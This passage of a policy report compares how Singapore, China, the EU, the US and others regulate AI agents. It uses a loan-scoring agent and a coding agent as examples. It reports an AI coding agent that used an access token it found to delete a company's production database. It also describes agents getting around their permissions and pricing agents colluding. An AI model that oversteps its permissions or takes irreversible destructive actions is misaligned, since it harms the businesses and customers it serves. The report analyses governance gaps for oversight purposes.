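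The parliamentary inquiry wants to go further and place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. Such experts might have learned of the breach when OpenAI did, and could have told the government before the company finished checking the facts.

A company would commit the proposed offence if it developed a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company took poor precautions, but not that anyone intended the break-in. Even so, the Medicare breach might not qualify, since its effects were minor and nobody has defined "harmful conduct". Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

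### A new law or the existing ones

A year earlier, the government held that existing laws were enough. In December 2025 it dropped plans for tougher rules on high-risk AI and left each regulator to deal with AI in its own field (TimesLIVE's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025)). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* argues that these laws are already enforced and that regulators keep adapting them. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School supported the approach because AI has so many uses, and preferred to look for gaps before writing new law, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

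The same article quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, who compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. Greg Sadler, lead author of an expert survey from August 2025, accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. But he said in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that nobody was in charge of the risks of general-purpose AI. Of the 64 experts surveyed, 80% considered government measures against unauthorised actions by agents inadequate, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). A campaign group published the survey, so the percentage deserves some caution, but the Medicare breach was a good example of the experts' concern.

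The government had begun to change course before it knew about the breach. In July 2026 Albanese announced plans for national AI standards, and on 20 August parliament set up a committee to review whether existing laws were adequate (Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, complained in July that the plans would wrap AI in bureaucracy (The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*). By November the opposition was welcoming new safeguards, while warning against stifling innovation.

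Selvadurai's method of looking for gaps now supports a new law, though a fairly narrow one. The breach showed that a developer did not have to report what its agent had done, and that carelessness in testing had no clear legal consequence. No sector regulator could easily fill either gap. The breach revealed much less about whether Australia needs new rules for agents that assess loans or job applicants, where the deployer is known and discrimination and privacy laws already apply.

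Penalties are the harder question. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. But the threat of prosecution could make a company's lawyers slower to let it disclose an incident. The review's idea of protecting companies that report promptly is meant to reduce that risk, but if the protection is too generous, a company could neglect its precautions and escape the consequences by reporting on time.

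## The same agents under each framework: agreement, differences and gaps

Two invented agents make the schemes easier to compare. Agent A works at a bank. It reads loan applications and credit records, scores each applicant's ability to repay and recommends to a loan officer whether to approve the loan, but it cannot change a record or send a message. Agent B is a coding assistant at a small software company. It can write to the live database of customer data and runs commands without asking anyone first. The bank and the software company each bought their agent from a supplier that used another company's model.

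### Class, duties and enforcer

| Framework | Agent A: scores loan applicants, can only read | Agent B: writes code, can change live data | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No class; the domain and the personal data raise the impact of a failure | No class; write access and irreversible changes raise the impact, and a person should approve deletions | Nobody, though data protection and other general laws apply |
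| China's agent policy | Probably the stricter tier: filing, testing and possible recalls | Lighter tier for office work: self-assessment and platform rules | CAC and the financial regulator for A; mainly the company and its industry for B |
| EU AI Act | High-risk: risk assessment, documentation, registration and human oversight from December 2027 | Transparency duties at most | National authorities for the agents; the AI Office for the models inside them |
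| Joint guidance from six security agencies | Narrow access, as the agencies advise, but sensitive data | The riskier agent: less access, its own identity, approval before irreversible actions | Nobody |
| Canada's guide for federal staff | High-impact context: a public servant makes the final decision | Confirmation before updates, unless the impact is low and staff can trivially reverse them | Nobody, but a separate mandatory directive may cover A |
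| NIST's standards | No class | No class; general advice on narrow access | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No duties for the bank or its supplier | No duties for the software company or its supplier | State authorities, against developers of frontier models only |

Canada's row applies only if a federal department runs both agents, because the guide covers nobody else. China's entry for agent A is a guess, since the policy does not specify whether finance is a sensitive sector.

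The joint guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Credit records are sensitive, so a bank that took this limit literally would not use A, even though A has the narrow access that the guidance recommends.

Ordinary law narrows some of these differences, more for A than for B. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or an agent produced the score. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle a refused applicant to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes this right as narrower and more practical than the disputed "right to explanation" in data protection law.

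Existing rules can also stop applying when a bank switches to an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank replaced an older statistical credit score with Agent A, the guidance might therefore no longer cover the same decision.

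### Why use and permissions give opposite rankings

A regulator that sorts agents by use first considers what depends on the agent's output. A's score helps decide whether somebody can buy a home or a car. A wrong score harms the applicant through the loan officer's decision, so A's lack of write access makes no difference. The same method classes B as an office tool, and office tools are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

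A regulator that sorts by permissions starts with the worst an agent could do by itself. A can do nothing to the bank's records, but B can destroy a company's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. On Gleb Tsipursky's ladder for federal agencies, A would probably be at the bottom, as advisory AI, and B at the top.

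Each ranking is right about a different kind of loss. Suppose A wrongly refuses 1% of 50,000 applicants a year. The bank may never notice those 500 mistakes, because a refused applicant leaves no bad debt. B might complete 9,999 tasks correctly and then delete the database on the next one, but its owner would find out within minutes. Use-based rules are better for hidden losses that fall on outsiders, while limits on permissions are better for sudden damage. But an agent with write access can also hurt outsiders, as GovTech Review's gym-booking case showed.

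Permissions are also harder to list than they look. Mohanty describes an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. The agent stays within its permissions but may still violate somebody's privacy.

IMDA's risk factors include both approaches but are unweighted, so they don't determine which agent ranks higher. Liu and colleagues propose a scheme that does produce a single result. It shares the initials ARC with GovTech's framework but is a separate project. A company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. For authority to act, read-only access scores 1 and full power to execute transactions scores 3. A single 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious risk.

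Agent A handles regulated financial data, which scores 3. This puts it in the top tier even if it scores 1 on the other eleven dimensions and averages only 1.17. Agent B also reaches the top tier, because its changes may be irreversible. Liu and colleagues also use the average score to separate low risk from medium, but under their rules it has no effect. An agent whose highest score is 1 must average exactly 1, and a highest score of 2 or 3 determines the tier whatever the average. Apart from a rule on autonomy, then, only an agent's highest score affects its tier. A bank would probably find most of its useful agents in the top tier, and the tiers would not help it choose which to examine first.

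Two separate ratings would be more useful than one. A high rating for the stakes of a decision could lead to bias tests and an explanation for the applicant, while a high rating for permissions could lead to approvals and backups. A and B would then each get the controls they need.

### What Agent B can do: the PocketOS deletion

A real example of Agent B is the coding agent that erased the production database of PocketOS, a software company. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted the database and the backups stored with it, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's customers are car rental businesses, which relied on the database for their reservations.

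Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trials, and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable fix for an unrelated problem. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel them, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately.

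Railway restored the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The backups had only appeared to be gone, and Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disasters. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classifies the event as an incident, which means harm has occurred, rather than a hazard. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions significant data loss, which is out of date now that the data has been recovered, but the outage alone did real harm.

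A deployer could easily have underestimated this agent's risk by filling in IMDA's risk factors from the agent's official list of tools. They would have missed the token, which the agent found in a file. IMDA's advice to block access in the surrounding system would have helped only if somebody had also searched that system for forgotten credentials.

Reversibility, another of IMDA's factors, depended on the hosting company. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, so the same agent with the same token would now be much less dangerous. None of the frameworks in the first table places a binding duty on hosting companies to delay deletions by an agent like B, although one such delay protects all of a company's customers. The recovery also supports GovTech's decision to make recoverable copies its one essential control against accidental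 deletion.

Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but an agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong database. Abdelwahab is therefore too confident when he writes that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Where loss of control, misuse and cascades fall

The PocketOS deletion is hard to classify. The token was valid, and Railway's system accepted the request as it would have from a person, but nobody had asked for the deletion. In IMDA's terms, it was an unauthorised action, a disruption to a connected system, or both. It arguably meets the EU Code's broad definition of loss of control, though not on a systemic scale.

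| Framework | Loss of control | Misuse | Cascading failure | Is it binding, and on whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No heading; everyday cases count as unauthorised actions | Mainly attacks on a deployer's agent | An effect that makes the five harms worse | No; IMDA wrote it for deployers |
| China's agent policy and Framework 3.0 | A security problem in the policy; inherent and derivative risks in the Framework | Mostly application risks | Mainly under robots, vehicles and other machines | No; a mandatory standard for agent applications is due by about the end of 2027 |
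| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A systemic risk of the most capable models | Banned manipulation; weapons and cyber offence as systemic risks | No heading, but linked agents can count as one high-risk system | The Act binds providers and deployers; signing the Code is optional |
| Joint guidance | Mostly behaviour risks | Under the weakness that lets the attacker in | Mainly structural risks | No; advice for developers, sellers and users of agents |
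| NIST's standards and practices | Misaligned behaviour; "control incidents" in training and testing | Manipulated data and backdoors, with separate draft guidance on misuse | A proposed set of controls for groups of agents | No; organisations choose whether to follow them |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Part of catastrophic risk | Help with weapons; large-scale crimes without human oversight | No heading | Yes; developers of frontier models |

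The voluntary documents give similar advice under different headings. A company could use much the same identity checks, access limits, logs and approval steps for Agent B in Singapore, China and the Five Eyes countries, although the same accident would fall under a differently named category in each framework.

The binding rules cover very large harms from powerful models, or particular uses such as lending. An ordinary accident involving an agent with powerful permissions, like the one at PocketOS, is covered almost entirely by voluntary advice. Cascading failure has the weakest legal coverage of the three risks, since none of the binding texts in the table has a heading for it. The EU's draft rule on linked agents comes closest, but it applies only where the agents serve a high-risk purpose.

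### The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and India

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its National Cyber Security Centre helped write the joint guidance, so official UK advice also puts agent B's permissions first. The centre's advice, republished by New Business, says incident plans should cover agents' failures, misuse and loss of control. Agent A falls mainly under data protection law, whose regulator has also published material on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

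South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is binding and covers AI systems with varying degrees of autonomy. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes loan screening but not office coding assistance, so A brings duties on risk management, explanation and human oversight. The science ministry can fine violators up to 30 million won, but it announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

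Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 defines AI technology broadly enough to cover both agents. The Act has no risk classes or penalties, though the government can investigate harmful cases and advise the companies involved. Oversight of A and B would therefore depend on voluntary guidelines and existing laws on lending, privacy and contracts.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and rely largely on existing law. For agent A, a Reserve Bank of India report suggests that regulated firms "must continue to remain liable for any loss suffered by customers". For agent B, the company would have to rely mainly on the general guidelines and its contracts.

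### What studies of coverage can establish

Two studies from 2026 examine whether existing classifications cover the risks of agents. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from a US government database and used the language model GPT-4o mini to generate up to five risk scenarios for each task. They sorted the resulting 8,356 scenarios, together with 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with agents, into an older taxonomy of generative AI risks. They added new categories for scenarios that did not fit, and ended up with 15 categories in total.

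| Group | Share of generated scenarios | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions and outputs | 42.9% | Erroneous actions 30.6%; defective outputs 8.0%; discriminatory outcomes 4.2%; manipulative behaviour 0.1% |
| Harm to people | 32.0% | Capability erosion 21.3%; physical risks 5.6%; psychological and social risks 4.1%; job displacement 1.0% |
| Harm to organisations | 24.4% | Operational failures 8.9%; reputational risks 6.2%; financial losses 5.8%; strategic failures 3.5% |
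| Harm to society | 0.8% | Societal functioning 0.4%; environment 0.4%; geopolitical and security risks 0% |

Capability erosion means that workers lose skills or stop checking what the agent produces. In 97% of capability erosion scenarios, the agent assists a person instead of replacing one. Agent A assists a loan officer, so the officer's presence is weaker protection than it seems.

La Malfa and colleagues then looked for their 15 categories in ten existing classifications. Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, a central risk with A. None fully covered operational failures, which presumably include an outage like the one at PocketOS, and eight did not cover them at all. Only two fully covered erroneous actions. But the ten came from companies, researchers and advocacy groups, and none was a national framework for agents, so the comparison cannot show that governments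 have overlooked B's risks. IMDA, for example, lists erroneous actions and disruption to connected systems.

In a user test by La Malfa and colleagues, 26 workers each sorted five scenarios with three taxonomies. On a seven-point scale, they rated the new taxonomy 5.75 for ease of use, against 5.46 for the generative AI taxonomy it extends. They rated the new one higher in 54 comparisons, the older one higher in 30, and the two equally in 46. The paper reports a 64% preference for the new taxonomy, but this excludes ties, and the new taxonomy won only 42% of all comparisons. The three taxonomies had success rates of 97.7%, 96.9% and 96.2%, a difference of at most two of the 130 classifications. These measures don't show whether two people would file the same incident under the same heading, which matters most for incident statistics.

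Another 45 workers each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation and found them plausible, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten, so the 450 ratings cover only 100 scenarios, about 1% of the total. A second language model rated the rest.

The zero for geopolitical and security risks shows the method's limits most clearly. The language model had produced nothing that fitted this category, so the researchers had to build it from real incidents. Attackers had already used Claude Code for espionage by then, so the zero reflects the job tasks, the prompt and the model more than the actual risk. La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating any of the shares as real-world frequencies.

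Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, compared eight public categories of the company's taxonomy with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. They found a close match for bias and fairness in 12 of the 18, but for agentic AI in only five. For agentic AI, they found a weak match in the EU AI Act and NIST's general framework, and no match in the other 11, including TC260's framework. They say this is mainly because lawmakers and standards bodies finished most of these texts before agents were in wide use.

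The finding on China is already out of date because Galdon Clavell and colleagues refer to version 2.0 of TC260's framework, and version 3.0 has separate entries for agents. They also left out Singapore's framework and the joint guidance, two of the documents that deal most fully with agents. Eticas's own auditors made the matches and regard them as tentative. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also write that only four frameworks, all from 2025 or later, cover agents directly, which is inconsistent with the close match they record for an academic classification from 2024.

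Both studies suggest that older classifications have categories for more of Agent A's risks than Agent B's. An auditor can use this to see where a checklist needs additions. But the studies compared headings, and a law can apply to an event without naming it. The European Commission considers agents covered by the AI Act despite the weak match, and Agent A would be subject to extensive requirements under the Act as a credit system. Comparing headings also cannot show whether companies obey a rule or whether an authority has the staff to enforce it.

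### Enforcement gaps that the cases share

Regulators face four recurring problems besides the dispute over internal testing that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. The most common is that several firms are involved in a single agent. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS deployed the agent, Cursor's maker built it, Anthropic trained the model, and Railway ran the interface that carried out the deletion. Railway changed its system afterwards, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

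Mohanty's interviews show why such cases are hard to settle. Model developers want responsibility to lie "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means with the deployer. They say they see little of how customers use agents and that contracts restrict them from looking. Deployers answer that developers design the guardrails and determine how anyone can use the agent. Both descriptions are accurate, so responsibility would fall on the deployer if it depended on who can see how the agent is used, and on the developer if it depended on who controls how it can be used.

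The Reserve Bank of India's approach spares the victim this argument. A customer who loses money because of Agent A can claim against the bank, and the bank can then pursue its suppliers. The approach would help less after an accident with Agent B. A driver whose rental booking disappeared would have a contract with the rental business, the rental business with PocketOS, and PocketOS with Railway. Each would have to recover its loss from the next, possibly under terms that limit liability.

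Mohanty recommends keeping a record that cryptographically links each of an agent's steps to the one before, so that an investigator can work backwards from the failure. With such a record, investigators could have quickly seen where the PocketOS agent found its token, but they would still have had to decide whether PocketOS should have stored the token more safely or Railway should have delayed the deletion.

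Evidence and responsibility are harder to trace when an incident crosses borders. In a scenario from Mohanty, a bank uses one agent to check customers' identities, another to approve credit and a third to pay out loans. A foreign attacker exploits a weakness in the identity agent and creates false accounts. The credit agent relies on the identity check and approves loans, and the third agent sends the money abroad before anyone notices. Customers' identity documents end up on foreign servers. The bank's regulator can examine the bank, but the attacker, the money and part of the evidence are in other countries.

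Although the Medicare breach involved no criminal, national borders still mattered because a country's binding AI rules apply to foreign companies mainly through what they sell or operate there.

Openly released models weaken any rule that relies on a provider. If Agent B ran on a downloaded model, the developer could neither recall the model nor supply logs of what the agent did. Open-source agents raise the same difficulty. IMDA notes that OpenClaw's developers launched it with limited security controls and that its settings are permissive by default. Anyone who installs it has to tighten them, and a small company may not know how. Limits on credentials and delays on deletion still work because they do not depend on who made the model. A regulator could require deployers and hosting companies to use them, but it would first have to find the deployers, and no supplier keeps a list of everyone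 who has downloaded a model.

Harm is hardest to pursue when it results from agents interacting and none of them breaks a rule. Competition law generally requires an agreement or some contact between firms, and IMDA's colluding pricing agents may involve neither. Each agent could have modest permissions, pass its own tests and do what its owner asked. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member, so a group of low-risk pricing agents would still be rated low risk.

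Agent A could cause a similar harm. If ten banks bought it from the same supplier, an applicant it wrongly refused at one bank would probably be refused by the other nine too, and would have nowhere else to apply. This could happen even if each bank had tested its agent properly and kept its error rate low. No single bank could detect the problem from its own records, which do not show whom the others refused. A regulator would have to collect and compare refusals from all ten.
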